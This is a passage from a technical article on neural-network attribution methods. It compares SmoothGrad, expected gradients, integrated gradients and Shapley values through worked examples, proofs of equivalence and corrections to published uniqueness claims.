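The multiplier changes what an attribution means. For f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 10) with baseline (0, 0), the gradient is (3, 1) and the gradient times the difference is (3, 10). The first feature has the steeper slope, but the second contributes more to the score. Captum calls attributions without the multiplier local and those with it global. Smilkov and colleagues accept that the product makes sense as a contribution to a score, but warn that it can make patterns from the image appear in the attribution map. If a photograph has a sharp edge between black and white, the map may show that edge even if the gradients have none.

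### SmoothGrad as the gradient of a blurred model

Let f_σ(x) = E f(x + ε) be the average score over noisy copies of x. Each value of f_σ is a weighted average of the values of f around it, so f_σ is a blurred version of f. Its gradient is

∂f_σ(x)/∂xᵢ = E[ ∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ ]

which is exactly what SmoothGrad estimates. (Swapping the derivative and the average is allowed for a ReLU network, because the score is continuous and its slopes are bounded.)

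The noise has to be about as wide as a function's wiggles before it removes them. For example, the derivative of f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) swings between −9 and 11. Blurring f into f_σ leaves the straight part alone and multiplies the sine by exp(−(1000σ)²/2). With σ = 0.001, the derivative of f_σ still swings between about −5 and 7. With σ = 0.003, it stays between about 0.89 and 1.11.

Apart from sampling error, SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of f_σ, not of f. The two functions can differ a lot. At x = 1, the kink of the saturated function, f is 1, while f_σ with σ = 0.5 is 0.8 and has a slope of 1/2, halfway between the slopes of f on either side. For images, f_σ also includes scores for inputs that aren't possible images, because the noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range, as *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out.

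Blurring makes the explanation more stable. For f(x) = |x|, the plain gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, while SmoothGrad changes smoothly between them over a few σ. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) derive a general limit: if the gradient of f is never longer than G, SmoothGrad changes by at most G/(2σ) per unit of distance between two inputs. This constant is too small, since |x| has G = 1 and SmoothGrad changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ at zero. Their argument does work with G/σ, and doubling the noise still halves that limit.

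*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses SmoothGrad together with NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of its input, and FusionGrad, which adds noise to both. The expected gradients formula does not allow for noise in the weights.

### The extra term in the full formula

In the full formula, the noise appears in both the multiplier and the point where the gradient is taken. This makes the two correlated, so averaging over the noise does more than smooth the gradient.

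Write p = x′ + α(x − x′) for the point on the noise-free line. The noisy point is p + αε. Splitting the multiplier into xᵢ − x′ᵢ and εᵢ gives two averages:

E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(p + αε)/∂xᵢ ] + E[ εᵢ × ∂f(p + αε)/∂xᵢ ]

Stein's identity, a standard result about Gaussian noise, simplifies the second. For a sufficiently smooth function h,

E[ εᵢ h(ε) ] = σ² E[ ∂h(ε)/∂εᵢ ]

If h increases with εᵢ, high values of εᵢ tend to come with high values of h, so the average product of the two is positive. The steeper h is, the larger this average. For h(ε) = εᵢ, both sides equal σ².

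Here h is the gradient itself, ∂f(p + αε)/∂xᵢ. Its derivative with respect to εᵢ is α times the second derivative of f, where the α comes from the chain rule. The attribution is therefore

E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(p + αε)/∂xᵢ ] + σ² E[ α × ∂²f(p + αε)/∂xᵢ² ]

The first term is expected gradients with each gradient averaged over noise around its point on the line from baseline to input. The noise has spread ασ, which grows from 0 at the baseline to σ at the input. Applying expected gradients to the blurred model f_σ would instead average with the full spread σ everywhere, including at the baseline.

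The second term depends on curvature, and is positive if the score bends upwards in xᵢ and negative if it bends downwards. Since it doesn't contain xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a feature with the same value in the input and in every baseline can now get a nonzero attribution. For example, a black pixel compared with black baselines can get an attribution that comes only from this curvature and is proportional to σ². *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) extends this analysis to higher-order derivatives.

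In a ReLU network, the second term comes from the kinks between linear pieces, where the gradient jumps. Within each piece, the second derivative is 0. In the saturated example with input 1 and σ = 0.5, the attribution drops from 1 to 0.8. The first term is 0.87, because some of the noisy points land beyond the kink, where the gradient is 0, and the jump at the kink contributes the remaining −0.07.

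### Noise on the baseline instead

Suppose that the input stays as it is and the baselines are noisy copies of it, x′ = x + η, where η is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. This looks like a small change. But the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ is now −ηᵢ, which averages to zero, and Stein's identity turns the whole attribution into

−σ² E[ (1 − α) × ∂²f(x + (1 − α)η)/∂xᵢ² ]

Only second derivatives remain. A linear model gets an attribution of 0 for every feature, however large its coefficients.

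We can check this by hand with f(x) = x², whose gradient is 2x and second derivative is 2. With baseline 0 and noise on the input, each draw gives (x + ε) × 2α(x + ε) = 2α(x + ε)². The average of 2α is 1 and the average of (x + ε)² is x² + σ², so the attribution is x² + σ². The two-term formula gives the same result, with x² from the first term and σ² × E[2α] = σ² from the second.

When the baseline is x plus noise η, each draw gives −η × (2x + 2(1 − α)η). The −2xη term averages to zero, and the −2(1 − α)η² term averages to −σ².

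| Where the noise goes, for f(x) = x² | Result | At x = 3 with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere, baseline 0 | x² | 9 |
| On the input, baseline 0 | x² + σ² | 9.25 |
| The same noise on the input and on baseline 0 | x² | 9 |
| On the baseline only, around x | −σ² | −0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 2x | 6 |

Adding the same noise to the input and the baseline leaves the multiplier, which is their difference, unchanged. There is therefore no second-derivative term, and the result is integrated gradients for the blurred model. For x², this equals the noise-free value, because blurring only adds the constant σ².

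The −0.25 is correct as a comparison between x and nearby points. It equals f(x) minus their average score, which for x² is slightly higher than f(x). This kind of explanation therefore shows whether x is a local peak or dip, which people rarely want to know about a classifier.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) recommends such baselines to avoid a black baseline's bias against dark pixels. It suggests drawing the differences between baseline and input from a distribution with mean zero and small variance, and averaging over several baselines. This treats all pixels alike, but over many draws the averaging also cancels the first-order part of every attribution, which is most of what the user wanted.

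*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction for SHAP values and defines a method for each side of it. Neighbourhood SHAP changes the reference by giving more weight to background examples close to x, so the attributions sum to f(x) minus the average score in the neighbourhood. The attributions all approach 0 as the neighbourhood shrinks. In one example from the paper, x lies at a local minimum but still scores above the population average, so its ordinary SHAP value is positive and its Neighbourhood SHAP value is negative.

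Their other method, Smoothed SHAP, keeps the reference population unchanged and averages the SHAP values of inputs near x. This resembles adding noise to the input, but it uses real examples weighted by their distance from x instead of copies of x with Gaussian noise. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts fitness from weight and other features. A person's weight changes during the day, so an average of the attributions for nearby weights may be more useful than the attribution for one reading. They also let each feature have its own width, so age can stay fixed while weight varies. Captum accepts only one σ per input tensor, so age and weight get the same noise if they are columns of the same tensor.

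A local reference is useful for asking how a model behaves near a particular input. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues use a model whose output is 2x₂² if x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise. At x₂ = 2, crossing x₁ = 0 moves the output from −4 to 8. If both features have a standard normal distribution, the SHAP value of x₁ is 3.75 for every positive x₁ and −3.75 for every negative x₁, so x₁ gets the same attribution at 0.1 as at 3. Neighbourhood SHAP, which uses a local reference, gives x₁ a smaller attribution the further it is from 0.

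### SmoothGrad as a regression

Stein's identity also connects SmoothGrad to C-LIME, a method that uses no gradients. C-LIME is Agarwal and colleagues' continuous version of LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model, usually a linear one, to the network's scores for altered copies of the input. C-LIME makes the copies by adding Gaussian noise to x, then fits a linear model to their scores by least squares. Unlike ordinary LIME, it doesn't sort feature values into bins, weight the copies by distance or penalise the number of features used.

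With independent noise, the least-squares slope for feature i is the covariance of that feature with the score, divided by σ². By Stein's identity, this covariance is σ² times the average gradient. The slope therefore equals the average gradient, so C-LIME and SmoothGrad have the same expected value.

SmoothGrad gives 1/2 at the kink of the saturated function. The score of a noisy copy there is 1 + min(ε, 0), and its covariance with ε is σ²/2, so the regression slope is also 1/2.

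The equality holds for averages over infinitely many copies. In experiments with small networks and at most 15 features, Agarwal and colleagues found that the two methods nearly agreed after about 100 copies and that SmoothGrad settled faster. This difference would be much larger on images. A regression on 10,000 pixels has 10,001 unknowns, including the intercept, and needs at least that many copies for a unique solution, whereas Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in SmoothGrad beyond 50 copies.

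### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, fit eight methods, including SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP (the SHAP library's sampling method for arbitrary models), into one scheme. Each method approximates the network with a linear function near x. The methods differ in which nearby points count and in the measure of error.

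For SmoothGrad, the points are x plus Gaussian noise, and the error is the squared distance between the network's gradient and the linear function's constant gradient w. The mean of the network's gradients at these points is the w that minimizes the average error. SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. For integrated gradients with a zero baseline, the points are x times a random number between 0 and 1, so they lie on the line from 0 to x. As that number approaches 1, integrated gradients becomes gradient times input.

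Expected gradients isn't among the eight, but a similar argument would cover it, because its result is the vector with the smallest average squared distance to the products it averages. Every average has this property, so the fact that a gradient method can be written this way is weak evidence that it approximates the network well.

Han and colleagues prove a more useful theorem in the same paper, that no explanation works for every neighbourhood. If the network isn't linear, any linear approximation that fits it well in one neighbourhood will fit it badly in some other neighbourhood. They illustrate this with a small network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. They changed the features that each method ranked lowest, and counted a method as better if the prediction changed less. When they set these features to zero, integrated gradients, gradient times input, LIME,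 KernelSHAP and occlusion (removing one feature at a time) did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

The multiplier probably explains most of this. The network's test error was only 16% lower than that of a linear regression on the same data, so the network may be close to linear. In a linear model, setting feature i to zero changes the score by wᵢxᵢ, the quantity that the first group of methods ranks. Adding noise to the feature changes the score by wᵢ times the noise, so only the slope wᵢ matters in that case. This may also be one reason plain gradients did so badly in Erion and colleagues' benchmark, where every metric masks features.

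Han and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad, the plain gradient or C-LIME for continuous data, or else integrated gradients without the multiplier. They want the explanation of a linear model to return its coefficients w, whereas methods with the multiplier return wᵢxᵢ. This advice suits someone who wants to predict the effect of small changes. But it doesn't justify dropping the multiplier when the aim is to divide up a difference in score, because in the example with 3x₁ + x₂ the coefficients (3, 1) don't add up to the score of 13.

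### How the methods divide a joint effect

The framework of Deng and colleagues covers fourteen methods, including expected gradients. It is limited to methods that divide a difference between two scores among the features, so it leaves out SmoothGrad. It uses a Taylor series to write this difference as a sum of terms, each containing powers of the changes in one or more features. A term with one feature, such as x₂², belongs to that feature. The methods use different rules to share a mixed term, such as x₁²x₂, between its features.

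Integrated gradients divides a mixed term among its variables in proportion to their exponents, so x₁ gets 2/3 of x₁²x₂ and x₂ gets 1/3. The Shapley value with the same baseline divides each mixed term equally among its variables. Expected gradients applies the integrated gradients rule for each baseline and averages the results.

Deng and colleagues call an assignment correct if each mixed term goes entirely to the features that occur in it. Both rules satisfy this condition, so the framework can be used to identify exactly where the methods differ, but not to decide which is right. It also requires smooth functions. ReLU networks have no Taylor series at their kinks, so Deng and colleagues use a smooth approximation of the ReLU.

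### What a shared formula is good for

If two methods are proved to have the same expected value, results about that value for one also hold for the other. Agarwal and colleagues proved their stability limit for SmoothGrad and got it for C-LIME without further work. Special cases of one formula don't share results like this, because changing a setting changes what the formula measures. For x² at x = 3, different settings gave 9 (a contribution relative to zero), 6 (a slope) and −0.25 (a comparison with nearby points).

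A common formula also does not establish that any of its cases reveals much about the network. If a model has a single feature, completeness forces integrated gradients to equal f(x) − f(x′). Every function with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1 therefore gets an attribution of 1 at x = 1 with baseline 0, whether it rises steadily, jumps near the end or oscillates on the way. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues more generally that one cannot deduce anything about a decision function from a single explanation without assuming that the function is simple or that the explanation stays stable nearby.

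## When does the result equal a Shapley value?

SHAP's project page lists two conditions under which expected gradients approximates SHAP values, one on the model and one on the data. The shape of the model determines whether expected gradients equals interventional SHAP, and the relationships between features in the data determine whether interventional SHAP equals conditional SHAP. In Janzing and colleagues' example with two identical features, expected gradients equals interventional SHAP because the model is linear, but conditional SHAP differs from both.

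Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over baselines. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, prove that SHAP values for a background distribution are likewise the average of the Shapley values for single baselines. The two methods therefore agree if integrated gradients equals the Shapley value for each baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee needed the theorem to correct an earlier method, DeepSHAP, which had used the average input as its only baseline and so could give a different result. For example, take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) and (1, 1) as equally likely baselines. The single-baseline values are (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 0), which average to (1/4, 1/4), but using the average input (1/2, 1/2) as the only baseline gives (3/8, 3/8).

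The proof starts from the conditional expectation in Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP but replaces it with the interventional one in its second line, so the theorem is about interventional SHAP. If integrated gradients equals the baseline Shapley value for every baseline in D, then expected gradients equals interventional SHAP. Chen, Lundberg and Lee didn't expect this to hold in general. They write that Aumann-Shapley values, which integrated gradients computes, "fundamentally differ" from the SHAP values they want. Lundberg and Lee also co-wrote the expected gradients paper in the same year.

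### The diagonal and the edges of a box

With two features, the baseline x′ and the input x are opposite corners of a rectangle. The other two corners are hybrid inputs, which take one feature from x and the other from x′. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal from x′ to x. The Shapley value averages the attributions from two routes along the edges, one where x₁ changes first and one where x₂ changes first. Only one feature changes along each edge, so that feature gets the whole change in score.

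With n features, the rectangle becomes a box with 2ⁿ corners and n! routes along its edges from the baseline to the input. A path method adds up gradient times movement along one path between those two points. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) therefore treats the Shapley value as an average of n! path methods. Integrated gradients is a path method that uses a single path.

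Sundararajan and Najmi compare integrated gradients with the Shapley value on f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)³, with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1). The score rises from 0 to 216. On the straight path from baseline to input, the features sum to 6α, so both partial derivatives equal 3 × (6α)² = 108α², which averages 36 as α goes from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients therefore attributes 5 × 36 = 180 to x₁ and 1 × 36 = 36 to x₂. The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can change. Feature x₁ adds 125 if it changes first and 216 − 1 = 215 if it changes second, which averages 170. For x₂ the two contributions are 1 and 91, which average 46.

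Their other example is the smaller of two numbers, f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), with the same baseline and input. The points on the diagonal are (5α, α), where the minimum is always x₂, so the gradient is (0, 1) along the whole path and the attributions are (0, 1). On the edge routes, the first feature to move leaves the minimum at 0, because the other feature is still 0. The second to move raises it to 1. Each feature moves second in half of the orders, so the baseline Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5).

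In their February 2020 preprint, Sundararajan and Najmi give 2.5 and −1.5 instead, which does not follow from their definition. These numbers would result if an absent feature were left out of the minimum instead of being set to its baseline of 0, so that x₁ alone scored 5 and x₂ alone scored 1. They interpret the pair as x₁ pushing the minimum up and x₂ pushing it down. But with a baseline of 0, raising either feature can never lower the minimum, so neither feature's contribution is negative, whatever order they are added in. They are still right that integrated gradients credits only x₂, the smaller feature, while the Shapley value credits both because both have to be present, and that neither answer is clearly better.

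Splitting each feature's change into smaller steps brings the edge routes closer to the diagonal. Suppose each feature moves from x′ᵢ to xᵢ in m equal steps, and each step is a separate player. When these players arrive in random order, the route is a staircase through the box. If m is large, about the same fraction of every feature's steps has arrived at any moment, so the staircase stays close to the diagonal. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that for a smooth function, the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's steps approaches its integrated gradients attribution as m grows.

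For the function x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), x₁'s shares over the m steps add up to 2/3 − 1/(6m). This total is 1/2 for m = 1, which is the ordinary Shapley value. It rises to 0.58 for m = 2 and 0.65 for m = 10, and approaches the integrated gradient, 2/3, as m grows.

### Functions on which the two agree

The equality is easiest to see for an additive function, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), where each fᵢ can be any differentiable function. Changing feature i from its baseline value x′ᵢ to xᵢ changes the output by fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ), regardless of which other features have already been changed, so this difference is the feature's Shapley value. Integrated gradients gives the same difference, because the partial derivative for feature i depends only on xᵢ and is integrated from x′ᵢ to xᵢ.

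The two methods also agree on functions that are linear in each feature when the others are held fixed, such as x₁x₂ or x₁x₂x₃, even though these functions can contain strong interactions. If feature j moves a fraction α of the way from x′ⱼ to xⱼ, the score of such a function is (1 − α) times the score with x′ⱼ plus α times the score with xⱼ. This is also the expected score when feature j is set at random, to xⱼ with probability α and to x′ⱼ otherwise. Setting every feature except i this way, independently, replaces the point on the diagonal with a random group S of present features, which includes each feature other than i with probability α.

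The slope in xᵢ is constant when the other features are fixed, so (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ is the full change in score when feature i changes from x′ᵢ to xᵢ. The integrand at position α is therefore the average marginal contribution of i to the random group S, and integrated gradients averages this over α.

Suppose each player arrives at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1, so that all orders are equally likely. If player i arrives at time α, each of the others has already arrived with probability α. Averaging i's marginal contribution over α gives the Shapley value, and integrated gradients computes the same average.

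Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove the case of a product by calculating the integral

∫₀¹ αᵏ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ dα = k! (n − 1 − k)! / n!

The left side is the probability that exactly the k members of a given group arrive before i, and the right side is that group's weight in the Shapley formula. The function x₁x₂, with baseline (1, 1) and input (3, 2), is an example small enough to check by hand. Its score rises from 1 to 6. On the straight line from baseline to input, x₂ averages 1.5 and x₁ averages 2, so integrated gradients assigns 2 × 1.5 = 3 to x₁ and 1 × 2 = 2 to x₂. If the features change one at a time, x₁ adds 2 or 4 and x₂ adds 1 or 3, depending on which feature changes first. The averages, which are the Shapley values, are also 3 and 2.

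Both methods are linear in the function they explain, so they also agree on any sum of such functions. They therefore agree on every quadratic function as well as every linear one, because a term like x₁² is additive and a term like x₁x₂ is a product.

### Where they part

The simplest polynomial on which integrated gradients and the Shapley value disagree is x₁²x₂. Integrated gradients divides the score in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally. For the input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the gradient at the point (α, α) on the diagonal is (2α², α²), which averages to (2/3, 1/3) as α goes from 0 to 1. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can change, each of which follows the edges of the square. The feature that changes second gets the whole score of 1, so the average is (1/2, 1/2).

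Feng and colleagues work out both attributions for this kind of function with an arbitrary baseline. Subtracting one from the other shows that, for x₁²x₂, integrated gradients gives x₁ more than the Shapley value by

(x₁ − x′₁)² × (x₂ − x′₂) / 6

This also explains the gap between 180 and 170. The cube (x₁ + x₂)³ expands to x₁³ + x₂³ + 3x₁²x₂ + 3x₁x₂². The first two terms are additive, so they don't contribute to the gap. The third term gives x₁ an extra 3 × 25/6 = 12.5 and the fourth takes away 3 × 5/6 = 2.5, which leaves a difference of 10.

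The gap contains three factors that each scale with the distance between baseline and input, so halving that distance divides the gap by 8. For a smooth model and baselines close to the input, the two methods nearly agree. This may not hold if the model has a kink. If the input moves from (5, 1) to (0.05, 0.01), the two methods' attributions for min(x₁, x₂) shrink to (0, 0.01) and (0.005, 0.005), but their relative difference stays the same.

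Gaps of opposite sign can also cancel when expected gradients averages over baselines. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), the baseline (0, 2) gives (4/3, −1/3) with integrated gradients and (3/2, −1/2) with the Shapley value. Averaging these with the results for the baseline (0, 0) gives (1, 0) for both methods, although they disagree for each baseline alone. The gaps cancel because the two baselines lie symmetrically around the input in x₂, which will rarely happen in real data.

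Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue for dividing the score by exponents with a more extreme product, x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. The Shapley value still divides the score equally, which they call naive, while integrated gradients gives the first feature 100/101 of it. But the exponents depend on how the features are coded. For example, if a model computes the volume of a cylinder, πr²h, from the radius r and the height h, with baseline 0, integrated gradients gives 2/3 of the volume to the radius. If the inputs are the area of the base and the height, the volume is a plain product, and the area gets only 1/2. The Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases, because it uses only the scores at the corners of the box, and recoding a feature doesn't change those.

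Integrated gradients, for its part, ignores the corners other than x′ and x. This matters for features that are either present or absent, like fever and cough in Lundberg and Lee's sickness score. The functions

5x₁ + 5x₂ − 8x₁x₂ and 5x₁ + 5x₂ − 8x₁²x₂

give the right score for every possible patient, so for a patient with both symptoms the Shapley values are still (1, 1) with either function. Integrated gradients gives (1, 1) for the first function and (−1/3, 7/3) for the second. Nobody has half a fever, so no patient's data could reveal which of the two functions a network has learned, and yet the explanation depends on it.

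For images, the corners are odder inputs than the points on the integrated gradients path. Sundararajan and Najmi note that with a black baseline, integrated gradients uses dimmed copies of the photograph, while the Shapley value uses copies in which a random selection of pixels is black.

To measure the disagreement for networks trained on data, Feng and colleagues simulated 10,000 examples from an additive function of five features and trained ReLU networks on them. The two methods agree exactly on the true function, and they differed only slightly on the trained networks at 100 test points. A second function, with eight features, included a product, a maximum and an absolute value. The methods disagreed even on this true function, and the differences were not much larger for a network trained on it. Feng and colleagues conclude that users can choose the more convenient method, and they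 favour the baseline Shapley value because it also works for decision trees, which have no useful gradient. These results are reassuring for small tables of data with a few mild interactions, but they have little bearing on image networks, which have thousands of features and much sharper curvature.

### What exactly has to be linear?

The documentation of the two libraries states the linearity condition in four different ways.

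| Where | What is linear |
|---|---|
| SHAP, version 0.20.2 | the model, approximately, between each background example and the input |
| SHAP, version 0.45.0 | a function that approximates the model between the same two points |
| Captum, algorithm page | the "explanation model", between inputs and baselines |
| Captum, reference page for GradientShap | the "explanation model", in the sense that feature effects add up |

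The early SHAP wording states a condition that a network can fail to meet, but the condition is too weak if "between" means on the straight line. Linearity guarantees agreement only if it holds on the whole box that has the baseline and the input at opposite corners. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) is linear on the line from (0, 0) to (5, 1), where it equals x₂. It also equals x₂ in a small neighbourhood of every point on that line except the baseline. The two methods still disagree, because the corner (0, 1) lies beyond the kink. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so the methods can disagree in the same way whenever the line stays within one piece and some corners of the box lie in others.

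The later SHAP wording turns the condition into a step that anyone can apply to any model, approximating it with a linear function. Many linear functions match x₁²x₂ at both (0, 0) and (1, 1). One is (2/3)x₁ + (1/3)x₂, whose coefficients are the average gradients on the line, so its SHAP values, (2/3, 1/3), equal the integrated gradients. Another is (1/2)x₁ + (1/2)x₂, with SHAP values (1/2, 1/2). The SHAP values of such a linear function are close to the model's only if the function is also close to the model at the other corners of the box.

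Captum's wording is weaker still. "Explanation model" is Lundberg and Lee's term for the sum

φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φᵢ is its attribution. This sum is linear whatever the attributions are. For min(x₁, x₂) at (5, 1), the pairs (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) both define a linear explanation model that goes from 0 to 1, and so does the mistaken pair (2.5, −1.5). A method that gave the whole difference in score to the first feature would have a linear explanation model too. The assumption therefore holds for every additive attribution method and can't make any two of them equal. Captum's condition only makes sense as a condition on the network itself.

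### The properties that separate the two methods

Shapley's uniqueness proof applies to players who are either present or absent. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that when features have a continuous range, infinitely many methods have the four properties behind Shapley's result. They add further properties until only one method remains.

| Property | What it requires | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley value |
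|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′) | yes | yes |
| Dummy | a feature that the model ignores gets 0 | yes | yes |
| Linearity | a weighted sum of models gets the same weighted sum of attributions | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | features with the same role and the same values in x and in x′ get equal attributions | yes | yes |
| Affine scale invariance | a feature's unit and zero point make no difference | yes | yes |
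| Proportionality | if f depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is 0, attributions are proportional to feature values | yes | no |
| Demand monotonicity | if f never falls as xᵢ rises, the attribution of feature i never falls either | no | yes |

In their account, adding proportionality to the shared properties singles out integrated gradients, and adding demand monotonicity singles out the baseline Shapley value. The examples with input (5, 1) show both failures. The cube depends only on x₁ + x₂, so proportionality requires attributions in a ratio of 5 to 1. Integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, which is that ratio, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46, or about 3.7 to 1.

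The minimum shows the other failure. When x₁ rises from 0.9 to 1.1 with x₂ fixed at 1, the integrated gradient of x₁ drops from 0.9 to 0, even though the minimum never falls as x₁ rises. The drop occurs because x₂ is now the smaller input along the diagonal. The Shapley value of x₁ rises from 0.45 to 0.5. If the model were deciding on a loan and x₁ were the applicant's income, a small increase in income could reduce its attribution to 0.

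Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that such sensitivity is possible in networks with ReLU or max units. They also show that the attributions can change only at a limited rate if the gradient varies smoothly. Where x₁ and x₂ are equal, the integrated gradients of min(x₁, x₂) don't exist, because the whole diagonal lies on the kink. Software still returns numbers there because it assigns a gradient to kinks by convention. Expected gradients largely avoids this jump if its baselines are spread out, because hardly any of the lines then run along the kink.

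Proportionality comes from cost sharing. If a return depends only on the total amount invested, each investor's share should be proportional to what they put in. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that this seems more natural for investors than for features of a model. Investors all contribute money, whereas features such as age and blood pressure are measured in different units. Demand monotonicity is easier to defend for models, because people will probably expect an explanation to satisfy it even if they have never heard of it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, since economists have shown that no cost-sharing rule can have every desirable property.

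### Corrections to the uniqueness claims

The first claims that integrated gradients is unique were too strong. Sundararajan and colleagues stated in 2017 that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy property and implementation invariance (two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions). They relied on a cost-sharing theorem by the economist Eric Friedman. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes that more demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's score can fall as a feature rises, and attributions can be negative, so the theorem doesn't apply.

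Their counterexample uses the product x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path passes through (0, 1) and (1, 1) before reaching the input. On the first leg, the product stays at 0. On the second, x₁ rises to 1 and gets an attribution of 1. On the third, x₂ falls back to 0 and gets −1. This method has all four properties, but it gives (1, −1), while every path without backtracking gives (0, 0). Friedman's theorem covers only averages of paths without backtracking, so it doesn't apply to this method.

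The repair is to add another property, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the score never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that, for smooth models, the methods satisfying this property, completeness, linearity and the dummy property are exactly the averages over paths without backtracking. They extend the result to ReLU networks under some technical conditions. Integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value both belong to this class, so these properties give no basis for choosing between them.

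Sundararajan and Najmi's argument has a similar gap. They claim that any method with linearity and affine scale invariance reduces to two cost-sharing problems. Lundstrom and colleagues refute this with a one-feature example, using a method that assigns f(x′) − f(x), which has the wrong sign. The method has both properties but gives the feature a negative share whenever the cost rises, so non-decreasing positivity rules it out. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then prove a corrected version, that integrated gradients is the only method with linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality on the functions for which it exists.

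The symmetry argument for the straight line also needed a correction. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn credit Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas with finding other single paths that preserve symmetry. Such a path follows the straight line whenever two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, and bends otherwise. Symmetry applies only in the first case, so it can't rule out the bend. Affine scale invariance rules it out by forcing the path to keep the same shape for every input and baseline. With both conditions, the straight line is the only possible single path without backtracking.

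### Symmetry when the baseline is random

All these uniqueness results assume a single baseline. Linearity, the dummy property and affine scale invariance also hold for expected gradients, because averaging over baselines preserves them, but symmetry does not always carry over.

Expected gradients can give different attributions to two features that play the same role in the model and have the same value in the input. For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂, the input is (1, 1), and the background distribution always produces the baseline (0, 1), the attributions are (1, 0), because only x₁ differs from its baseline. Interventional SHAP gives the same result, as it must for a linear model, so the difference comes from the baseline rather than from the use of gradients.

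The symmetry property for a single baseline doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the two features' baseline values are also equal. Lundstrom and colleagues give a version for random baselines, which requires the two features to be exchangeable in the background distribution. This means that swapping their values in every baseline leaves the distribution unchanged. Sundararajan and Najmi state the same requirement for interventional SHAP.

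Real data will often fail this test. In outdoor photographs, pixels near the top are mostly bright sky and those near the bottom are mostly darker ground. If a model adds up the brightness of all pixels, the same shade of grey gets a negative attribution at the top and a positive one at the bottom.

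## What does it mean to assume that features are independent?

The independence assumption matters only to users who want conditional SHAP, not interventional SHAP. But Captum's reference page lists independence as an assumption of GradientShap itself, so the wording on SHAP's project page is more accurate.

Janzing and colleagues' twin features are always equal (both 0 or both 1, with equal probability). For f = x₁ at the input (1, 1), expected gradients attributes (1/2, 0) to the two features, and conditional SHAP attributes (1/4, 1/4).

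### Why independence closes the gap

In Sundararajan and Najmi's proof, it's enough to show that both versions of SHAP assign the same value v(S) to every group S of present features, because both use the same Shapley formula.

1. The hybrid inputs of interventional SHAP take the features in S from x, so a random baseline's own values for these features play no role.
2. If the features are independent, the absent features have the same distribution among the baselines that happen to match x on S as among all baselines. Averaging over the matching baselines alone therefore gives the same result.
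3. A baseline that matches x on S is identical to its hybrid input. The average is then the expected score over inputs that match x on S, which is how conditional SHAP defines v(S).

With the twins, step 2 fails, because a baseline that matches x on one feature always matches it on the other too.

The proof needs independence between whole groups of features, which is why Sarpong and Commey state the condition as mutual independence. A table of pairwise correlations can't establish mutual independence. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips and x₃ is 1 exactly when they differ. Any two of these features are independent, but together they determine the third. For f = x₁ at the input (1, 1, 0), interventional SHAP gives (1/2, 0, 0), while conditional SHAP gives (1/3, 1/12, 1/12) because x₂ and x₃ together determine x₁.

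### Independent draws change what there is to explain

Shuffling each column of the background data separately makes the features independent, as the assumption requires, but it also changes what the attributions explain. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the product f = x₁x₂. On the twin data, the product averages 1/2. Shuffling adds the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which score 0, so the average drops to 1/4. The input still scores 1, so the attributions now have to add up to 3/4 rather than 1/2.

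| Background for f = x₁x₂ | Average score | Total to explain | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
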